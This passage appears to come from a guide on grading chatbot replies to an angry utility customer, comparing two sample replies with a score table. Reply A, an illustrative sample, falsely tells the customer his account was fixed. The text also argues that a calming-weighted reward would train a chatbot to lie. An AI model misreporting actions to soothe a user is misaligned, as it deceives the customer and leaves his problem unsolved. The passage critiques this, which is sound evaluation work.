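Reply A: "I'm so sorry. I completely understand your frustration, and this is absolutely our mistake. I've fixed your account, so there's no need to be upset."

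Reply B: "Nobody should lose power over a bill they've paid. I can't see your payment in our records yet, so I've stopped the disconnection for seven days while we trace it."

In reply A, the chatbot has not changed anything in his account. In reply B, it really has postponed the disconnection. The table gives one reasonable set of scores from 0 to 3.

| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Calming | 3 | 2 |
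| Honesty | 0 | 3 |
| Problem solved | 0 | 2 |
| Respect for his anger | 1 | 3 |

Reply A is more calming at first because it gives him everything he wants to hear. He may well shout again when he reads in reply B that the company can't see his payment. But reply A contains false information about the account and an admission of a mistake that nobody has established, and with it his power will still go off as planned. Reply B keeps the power on for a week, but the payment is still missing, so reply B gets a 2 for solving the problem.

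On respect, reply A names his frustration in a stock phrase and then tells him he has no reason for it. A model that calls anger acceptable when asked directly can still reply this way, since its implicit judgments of emotions may be stricter than its stated ones. Reply B never mentions his feelings, but its first sentence treats his anger as a response to a real wrong. That sentence is true whether or not he paid, so the chatbot doesn't doubt him or pretend to know. Reply B also ignores the word "thieves," as a good clerk would, and leaves the receipt for later.

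Some graders would prefer reply A because it apologizes, takes responsibility and announces a solution in the order that EmoS rewards. It also validates a feeling, which reply B doesn't do explicitly. If the four criteria are weighted equally, reply B wins with an average of 2.5 to reply A's 1. But if calming counted for more than 70 percent of the total and the other three criteria shared the rest equally, reply A would win, and a chatbot trained on that total would learn to lie. Making honesty a requirement is safer, because a false reply would then fail however soothing it was.

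The company can judge some of the items in the table without a model. Its own records show whether the chatbot postponed the disconnection and whether what it said was true. The customer's next message gives some idea of whether he calmed down, and he can say whether he felt respected. The company should ask him again after a week, when reply A's score for calming would be very different.

Reply B's score also depends partly on what the company lets the chatbot do. If the chatbot couldn't postpone a disconnection, its best honest reply would be to say that it can't see the payment and is passing him to someone who can stop the cutoff. That would calm him less and wouldn't yet solve his problem. Letting the chatbot postpone disconnections would help with that, but training it on more conversations with angry customers wouldn't help much.
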